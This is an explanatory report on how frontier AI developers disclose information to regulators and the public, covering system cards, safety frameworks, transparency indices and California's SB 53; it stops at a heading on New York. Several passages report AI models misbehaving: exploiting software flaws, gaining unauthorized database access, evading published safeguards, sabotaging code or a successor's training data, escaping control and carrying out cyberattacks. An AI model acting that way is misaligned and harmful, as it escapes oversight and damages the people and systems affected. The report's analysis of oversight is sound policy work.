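# How AI developers can be kept transparent to regulators and the public

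## What does transparency from an AI developer consist of, and why must it be continuous?

A company that builds advanced AI is transparent when it gives outsiders enough accurate information to judge its models and its conduct. This includes information about the data behind a model, the tests the company ran on it, its safeguards, how people use it, and any accidents. The company publishes some of this on its website and shares some in confidence with a government office or with outside examiners to whom it grants access. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) sorts the information by stage. "Upstream" information covers the inputs and decisions that precede training, model-level information covers the model itself, and "downstream" information covers the model's dealings with users and its effects on society.

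The rules now in force apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that use the most computation to train general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Legislators have mostly identified these companies by a computing threshold, measured in floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A developer that uses more operations than this to train a model is subject to the law, or to its heavier duties. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

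Training compute is a proxy for the risk that legislators care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier by capability instead, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, because capability bears more directly on risk. The advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, treats training compute as a useful proxy for capability but points out that a fixed threshold will cover a large number of models unless legislators keep raising it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, would use the threshold only as a simple first filter, because it does not measure how widely people use a model and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given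 capability requires.

Developers explain themselves mainly through safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models, including which abilities would be dangerous, how the company tests for them, and what precautions it takes when a model has them. A system card reports a particular model's tests, limits and safeguards, and so records how the company applied its framework to that model. California law requires its own version of the card, called a transparency report, but accepts a system card in its place, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes an emerging consensus on regulating through published safety frameworks, with laws or bills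 on that pattern in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

### What outsiders do not know

Outsiders sometimes cannot even tell which developers a compute threshold covers. Epoch AI listed 33 models above the European threshold through mid-2025, but for many of them the developers had published too little to calculate training compute directly, so Epoch estimated it from test scores. For models whose training compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch could say only that training probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a range that includes California's threshold.

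Stanford researchers have tried to measure the gap as a whole with their Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they make public. Bommasani and colleagues report that in 2024 the average developer scored 32% on where its training data came from, 47% on the risks of its models, 31% on what it did to reduce those risks and 15% on the effects of its models once in use. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* reports that average scores fell by 17 points in 2025. An index of this kind cannot show whether what companies publish is true.

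That second problem is especially serious for test results. Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents seldom give the precise conditions of a test or reasons to think its result holds in ordinary use, and that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The company knows all of this, as well as how its safeguards work and where they have failed. Some silence about safeguards is defensible, since a detailed account of one can help someone get round it.

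Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, is harder still to see from outside. Developers now use their own models for programming and AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to know to judge the danger, including how much of the company's computing goes to these models, whether they run for seconds or for days without a person steering them, and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The concern is that a faulty or compromised model with this access could insert exploitable weaknesses into code or corrupt its successor's training data.

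Transparency also covers accidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Because the developer holds the logs of such an event, everyone else depends on the developer's account of it, unless a victim notices first.

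### The public, the regulator and the auditor

Information is useful only to someone who can act on it, and the three main audiences can do quite different things.

Members of the public have the least power to insist on an answer, but journalists, academics and civil-society groups are often the first to identify harm from a technology. For that reason, Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often favour publication. Publication also lets customers compare products, and rivals may feel pressure to match a company with better practices. It leaves a record that anyone can later compare with the company's conduct, although the public cannot inspect the evidence behind the company's statements.

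A regulator can demand information that a company would rather keep private, and can punish refusal where the law allows. It can also receive material in confidence that is too sensitive to publish, compare reports from several companies, and alert another agency when a problem falls in that agency's field. But its capacity is limited, and Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for the expertise and speed needed to check frontier models.

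An auditor examines the evidence directly. With enough access, outside examiners can run their own tests, read internal risk assessments and interview staff, then publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential information behind it. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which he could not have done by reading a system card. But an auditor cannot order the company to fix anything, and usually gets access only if the company agrees.

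A developer may therefore need to disclose the same fact to different audiences at different times. Charnock and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer tell auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell the public after a short delay. They also suggest that companies publish a summary of the tasks their models do internally, but share the details of each research process only with regulators and trusted examiners.

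### Six questions for any transparency rule

Laws, codes and voluntary promises on transparency vary in wording, but six questions are enough to describe any of them: who discloses, what they disclose, to whom, when, who checks, and what happens if the company does not comply. The questions are most useful for finding what a rule leaves out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to inform governments about dangerous models, and the table applies the six questions to that promise.

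| Question | What can vary | The developer's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who tells? | The company alone, or also its staff and outsiders | The company |
| What? | A fixed list, or whatever the company selects | "Relevant information", which "may include" the model's risky characteristics |
| To whom? | The public, a regulator, an auditor | "Appropriate government authorities" |
| When? | At release, on a schedule, after an event | When the company judges that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
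| Who checks? | Nobody, a regulator, an auditor | No outside checker |
| What follows if it does not? | Nothing, bad publicity, a penalty | No stated consequence |

The last two rows weaken a promise that otherwise sounds substantial. Even in the rows above them, the company makes every judgment itself, including whether it is time to tell anyone. A statute can close such gaps. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to a named state office within 15 days. But statutes can have gaps too. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and noncompliance was widespread as a result.

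### Why a report at release goes out of date

Of the six questions, "when?" is the easiest to answer badly. Much of the relevant history may happen before a company releases a model. Release is still the natural moment for disclosure, because the company has just finished its tests and people are paying attention. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, and Anthropic reported a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who used a preview version. A document that first appears at release comes too late to inform anyone about risks during such a period. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos, and reported a leap in its hacking ability, before releasing it, so early disclosure is possible. But Anthropic did this voluntarily, since California requires a transparency report only when a developer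 makes a model available to others.

Transparency also depends on when companies assess risks, because reporting rules can't make information timely if the assessment itself is late. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

A model and its uses keep changing after release. Developers retrain it, alter the software around it and connect it to new tools, while users apply it to tasks nobody tested. If a company reports that a model could not carry out a cyberattack when it could only write text, that is little evidence of what the same model can do once it can run programs and browse the web. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and their reasoning applies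 equally to a system card.

Companies also change the policies they ask outsiders to judge them by. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind has updated its safety framework to add manipulation and misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend). A reader who knows only the older version would therefore be wrong about what the company now tests for. The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can meet the AI Act, addresses a similar problem in technical documentation. Companies that sign it must keep their documentation current and retain every earlier version for ten years, according to the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). Regulators can then see what changed, which they couldn't do if companies overwrote old versions without notice.

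Disclosure can be continuous without developers reporting everything all the time. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each aspect of a company according to how quickly it changes. Examiners would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a training run, release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover what changes from day to day. Examiners would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would expire when those conditions changed. For models used internally, Charnock and colleagues propose new test scores at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. How to decide what counts as a major change is still unresolved. Accountants have conventions for when a sum is large enough to matter, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed equivalent.

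### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

The California Report makes the fullest official argument for a system of this kind. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier state bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked a group of scholars to work out what the state should do instead. The group published the report in June 2025 without endorsing any particular bill.

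Bommasani and colleagues describe a dilemma for legislators, who may impose useless rules if they act early on thin evidence, but may be too late to prevent irreversible harm if they wait for proof. One way out is to make producing evidence the law's first aim. The state should trust developers enough to draw on their expertise, since they understand their own technology best, and should require them to disclose what they know. Because developers also have a financial interest in a reassuring answer, the state needs to verify those disclosures by having people with no such interest test them and by protecting employees who report wrongdoing from retaliation.

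The historical support comes from the tobacco and energy industries. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm while the companies paid for a public campaign of doubt. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required them to print one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". This disclosure conveyed far less than the manufacturers knew. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence in time to use it.

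Some commenters on a draft found the comparison unfair, because AI companies already publish system cards and invite outsiders to attack their models. The report disclaims any suggestion that AI companies share the motives of tobacco firms, and two notorious cases cannot show how often companies mislead the public. But the argument holds even if companies act in good faith, because it requires only that a company know more than its overseers and prefer one answer to another. Both are true of every frontier developer.

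The report also takes up the costs of transparency, and pairs each with a reply:

- Disclosure may expose personal data. Most of what the public needs to know about a model, however, contains none, the exceptions being detailed records of use and some internal training data.
- It may help attackers. Developers can describe risks in general terms and hold back a specific flaw until those able to repair it have had notice.
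- It may give away trade secrets. Publishing what competitors already know costs little, and the rest can go to the government alone, provided the government can keep it safe.
- It may amount to compelled speech, which the US Constitution restricts. Courts are likelier to uphold a duty to state facts that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and not unduly burdensome to report.
- It may delay innovation. Companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes, and a government can avoid asking for it twice.

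These replies are persuasive for some kinds of information and less so for others. A company's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, unlike a release date, is partly a judgment. Rivals may already know roughly how a model performs, but they are unlikely to know how its developer uses it to build the next one, which is just what a regulator would like to learn. Charnock and colleagues add two dangers specific to disclosures about internal deployment. News that a company has moved much of its computing to internal research could push competitors to do the same, and a misaligned model could use a published account of its safeguards to evade them. Bommasani and colleagues answer in general terms that the industry is still opaque enough to disclose considerably more before facing a serious trade-off. The index scores above supported that view in 2025, but it will be harder to defend once companies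 have made the easy disclosures.

Another objection is that transparency may achieve too little. A company can publish accurate information without changing its conduct, and some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure pursued in place of real change. Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure alone neither repairs harm nor prevents more of it. They recommend publishing widely, so that reporters and researchers as well as officials can use the material, and deciding beforehand who will analyse it and what decisions will depend on it.

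California's legislators took up the approach quickly. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener presented the amended SB 53 as building on the working group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*), and the bill became law that September. Disclosure was the easier half to enact. More than a year later, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list a stronger system of evaluation and assessment among California's needs.

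## What have developers disclosed voluntarily, and has it lasted?

AI developers published a good deal about their models before any law required it, and part of that practice has lasted. The largest developers now usually publish system cards and safety frameworks, but several have stopped disclosing facts about how they build their models, and some have loosened public promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. Axios added that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

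### From model cards to public promises

Researchers started the practice of voluntary disclosure. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces it to datasheets, which record where a dataset came from and what it contains, and to model cards, which apply the same idea to a trained model. Model cards date from 2019, and system cards grew out of them.

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request, and eight more companies signed that September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups the commitments under three duties: ensuring products are safe before release, securing models, and earning public trust. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

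The promises covered fewer models than they seemed to. The July text applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, and the September text to models more powerful than the best the signatory had already made. A company could therefore release a cheaper or weaker model without breaking its promise, however many people used it. Some signatories also reported nothing on things they had clearly promised. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about their commitment to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

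At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did so, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when researchers at SaferAI compiled *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

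### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest record of what companies disclose is the Stanford-led index, which has appeared three times. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer reveals what it pays the people who prepare its training data. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. Two researchers independently score each company on each indicator and settle their disagreements, and the company may then contest the result.

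| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public material | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored as one) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

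The average scores for 2023 and 2024 are hard to compare. The indicators stayed the same, but in 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) calculates that information companies published for the first time during this process added 14.2 points to the average score, about two thirds of the 21-point rise. Companies disclosed this information because the researchers asked for it and promised to publish the answers.

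The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Several became stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation" and had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because only they could supply facts that were not yet public.

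So the 17-point drop probably overstates the decline, but some companies did stop disclosing particular facts, which no change of method explains. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text) but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier a year later. Meta still disclosed which chips it used, but no longer how many. Other companies' scores rose even though the test had become harder. IBM's went from 64 to 95, and that of Writer, which sells models to businesses, went from 56 to 72.

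Companies have disclosed little about their training data in every edition. In 2025 they satisfied on average 15% of the indicators on the size and composition of that data, and eight of the 13 satisfied none. The averages were 26% for computing power and 25% for how people use the models. Ten companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. No company reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, so outsiders could not tell how much of a good score came from test questions that were in the training data.

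Companies disclosed much more about their models' capabilities than about risks or safeguards. Twelve of the 13 published capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Companies have a reason to publish capability scores, which help sell their products, and a reason to withhold risks that could help someone sue them.

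The large frontier developers all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but see little to gain from a high one. If that is right, publishing a ranking can keep a big company disclosing something, but will not get it to disclose much more.

### Cards that came late or not at all

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model, without a system card. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this violated commitments Google had made at the White House and at an international summit. Google published the card later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, and a spokesperson said it would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". The White House commitments allowed this reasoning because they covered only models that exceeded earlier ones overall. GPT-4.1 still beat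 some rival models at programming.

xAI's case is worse because the company had promised in its safety framework to share evaluation results. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed or would be published.

Developers also sometimes disclosed less about newer models than about earlier ones. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the company detected misuse and then warned, suspended or banned the user. Wan and colleagues found that its card for o3, a later model, gave much less detail about enforcement. Meta described the behaviours it restricted for Llama 2, but it did not do this for Llama 4 and published no technical report for that model.

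### What safety frameworks promise

A published framework may commit a company to very little. The SaferAI researchers graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The table gives the results for the four areas, which counted equally. Its last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks.

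| Area | Median | Highest company | All best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere scored lowest overall, at 8%. Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk. Every company scored below 25% on setting a checkable limit on the risk it would accept, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given release stayed within it. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven companies made no provision for internal audits of their risk management. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

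These scores measure frameworks against an ideal, and the researchers acknowledge that no AI company could be expected to match industries with decades of practice. The scores also reflect only what a company wrote down, not what it does. xAI scored 75% for its commitment to disclose risks publicly, despite the missing Grok 4 card. SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest, since it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the combined score of 54% does not depend on the ideal being realistic, because some company had already written each of those provisions. The gap between 18% and 54% is therefore at least partly a matter of choice.

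### Promises that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while the SaferAI researchers were grading them. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the August 2025 version it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers, and later said only that it might. It removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft, and Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

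The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework covered new risks, as the previous section noted, but was vaguer elsewhere. One threshold had covered models that could substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version dropped that figure and referred to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", and it lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

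Neither company clearly justified these changes. There could be good reasons for them, since a company may learn that it chose a threshold badly, or may simplify a public document while tightening its internal rules. Unless a company lists its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot tell a justified change from a weakened commitment.

Anthropic, by contrast, published its reasons at length when it weakened its own framework, which at least allowed critics to argue with them. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. The earlier version had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". When several companies each measure themselves against the others, a lower standard at one gives the rest a reason to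 follow, though there is some logic to Anthropic's argument for one company acting alone. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse the weakening.

### Voluntary disclosure in 2026

As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Axios reports that in July the institute gave its best overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

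Developers have added some information to their system cards. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) used five indicators to check what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about this monitoring. Each indicator had been covered by at least one company, but no company had covered all five. OpenAI was the first to include a measure of how much the monitoring helps in a regular system card. It has also published accounts of its own agents misbehaving.

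Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, observes that companies have made uneven progress on publishing information about the effects of models in use, and increasingly share it privately.

A more basic problem is that readers cannot be sure a card describes the model now in use, because developers can change a model after release without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell online access to models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers are now using the model described in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. It recorded such an upgrade in its public change log, but a customer who looked only at the name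 would not notice. Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive use in ways that could discourage outside testing. On Abraham and Bucknall's scale of post-release disclosure, the average company earned 44% of the available points, and Meta earned the least, at 22%.

### Why silence persists

Economic theory gives a reason to expect much more disclosure than this. Suppose that companies differ in quality, that customers cannot see the quality, and that any company can prove its quality at no cost. If every company stayed silent, customers would value each at the average, so companies above the average would gain by disclosing. Customers would then lower their estimate of those still silent, which would give the better companies in that group a reason to disclose too. This would continue until every company except the worst had disclosed.

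A cost of disclosure stops the process partway. In the standard example, quality *q* is distributed uniformly from 0 to 1, customers pay each company what they believe its quality to be, and disclosure costs *c*. If all companies below some quality *t* stay silent, their average quality is *t*/2, and customers pay them that. A company that discloses ends up with *q* − *c*. For the company exactly at the threshold the two choices are worth the same:

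*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and therefore *t* = 2*c*.

If *c* is 0.2, the 40% of companies with quality below 0.4 stay silent, and customers value each of them at 0.2. A company of quality 0.3 would keep only 0.1 after paying for disclosure, so it stays silent even though customers undervalue it. A company of quality 0.5 would keep 0.3, so it discloses. Companies below 0.2 benefit most from silence, because customers pay them more than they are worth. If *c* is 0.5 or higher, no company discloses.

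AI developers describe harms of this sort from disclosure. For 27 of the index's 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could expose trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. They link companies' decisions to stop disclosing some facts to the field's change from a research discipline into a commercial market. If that change made disclosure more harmful to companies, the example predicts that fewer would disclose. Raising *c* from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the share that stays silent, from 20% to 40%.

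The example rests on assumptions that fit AI poorly, and most of the differences give developers more reason to stay silent. It assumes that a disclosure proves something, but when customers cannot check a safety claim, a careless company can publish the same claim as a careful one, so the careful one gains little by disclosing. It also assumes that the audience notices when a company stays silent and pays less for its product as a result. Business customers may do so, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. The index's four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Ordinary users have less use for a description of training data. People who never use a model but might be harmed by it pay the developer nothing, so they cannot respond to silence by paying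 less.

The example also differs from AI in assuming that every company pays the same cost *c* to disclose, so only the weaker ones stay silent. In AI, the leaders may have the most to lose, because they have more that rivals would like to copy. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. IBM, which disclosed everything the index covered about computing power, put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, which is small compared with frontier projects. If strong companies have good commercial reasons to stay silent, customers can no longer take silence as a sign of poor quality, and weak companies can stay silent without appearing weak.

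Finally, the example has a single measure of quality, which each company knows. A real developer can publish the flattering measures and omit the others, as most do with capabilities and risks. It may also not know a result because it never ran the test. A company that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the test, particularly if it would feel obliged to publish the result.

By the same arithmetic, a legal duty to publish, such as some US states now impose, could lead more companies to disclose. If a silent company must pay a penalty *p*, the threshold falls to 2(*c* − *p*). With *c* at 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 halves the silent share to 20%, and a penalty of 0.2 leaves no company with a reason to stay silent. This holds only if someone detects the silence and collects the penalty. Even then, the penalty gives companies no reason to make what they publish accurate or specific.

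## What must developers publish under US state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which the largest developers first published voluntarily. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois postpones its most demanding duties for another year. Each law lets a large developer decide how strict its safety rules are, but requires it to publish them, follow them, and report how it applied them whenever it releases a major model.

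### Who must publish in California

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have begun training one and intend to pass that figure. The enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in the total, as well as the original run. For example, a company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's original training run is below the threshold. If it then uses 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the company becomes a frontier developer.

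Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of any company that controls it or that it controls, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory therefore counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue. A fast-growing independent company has only the lighter duties until the January after its revenue passes $500 million.

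Revenue measures a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance, not the danger of its models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Critics of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, had already objected to a fixed computing threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Broader criteria would cover smaller but capable models, but the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that they would also subject relatively harmless ones to needless regulation.

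SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

### What a safety framework must cover

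Only large developers must publish a framework, and it has to address only "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A framework can therefore comply without covering discrimination, privacy or a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user.

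Within those limits, the developer must describe its approach to ten matters:

- following national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
- applying safeguards in response to those tests
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
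- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets round the company's oversight

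The list specifies what a company must describe, but not what standards it must meet. For example, a company must describe how it sets its thresholds, but may set them as high as it likes. It must also describe its approach to third-party assessment, but the Act sets no minimum amount of assessment.

The developer must also implement its framework and comply with it. If a company promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons and then skips a test, it has broken the law. Under the voluntary system, a company that broke such a promise faced only bad publicity.

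The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A large developer that loosened its framework as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025 would now have to give its reasons. But the Act does not define a material change or set a standard for the justification. It also does not require the developer to keep the old version online, so a reader who wants to compare the two may need to have saved a copy.

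### Transparency reports and false statements

Every frontier developer, regardless of size, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every report must include seven items, none of which would help anyone judge how dangerous the model is: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

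A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its framework. These summaries are much more useful, but the Act does not require the test conditions or raw results that an outside expert would need to check a conclusion. A company that used no third-party evaluators can comply by reporting that. Because a system card can serve as the report, companies that already published good cards had little to change.

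Neither list includes training data. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians, including systems that are not frontier models, to post documentation about the data used to train them. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that such laws can produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning that shape AI systems stay hidden.

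SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban is not limited to the required documents, so a misleading claim in an interview could violate it. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect a company that reports a reassuring test result and later discovers a fault in the test, but it would not protect one that published the result while holding a contrary one.

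The ban makes it riskier for a careless company to copy a careful one's claims, but only if someone can discover that a claim is false.

### One developer's calendar for 2026

The table shows what SB 53 requires during 2026 of a hypothetical developer that had revenue of $3 billion in 2025 and has trained a model above the computing threshold.

| Date | Event | Document due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The Act takes effect | Safety framework, on the company's website |
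| 10 March | The company releases a new frontier model | Transparency report with all 11 items, by 10 March |
| Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | Staff use frontier models internally | Confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk, to OES |
| 1 June | The company raises the threshold at which it adds safeguards against biological weapons | New framework and justification, by 1 July |
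| 15 September | The company releases a version of the March model that it has retrained to work for hours without supervision | Second transparency report, by 15 September, if the framework classes the change as substantial |
| By the end of December | The company finishes its yearly review | None, unless the review leads to a material change |

The June change can take effect up to 30 days before the company has to disclose it. If the company released a model on 15 June under the looser threshold, it would have to publish that model's transparency report immediately, but readers might still have only the old framework to judge it by.

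The company's own definition of a substantial modification determines whether it must publish anything in September. In June it could also have narrowed that definition to cover only models trained from scratch, and it would then have had to publish a justification in July but no report in September. A smaller frontier developer has no such definition to apply, because the Act leaves the definition to the developer's framework and smaller developers don't need a framework. With revenue of $300 million, the company in the example would have had to publish only the seven basic items in March, and perhaps again in September.

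The publication calendar also includes no public document on internal use before 10 March, a gap that became important in 2026. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the summer's cyberattacks by AI models on the company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States happened during research, development and testing. The developers had not released the models involved, so no transparency report on them was due.

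### New York's rewritten law

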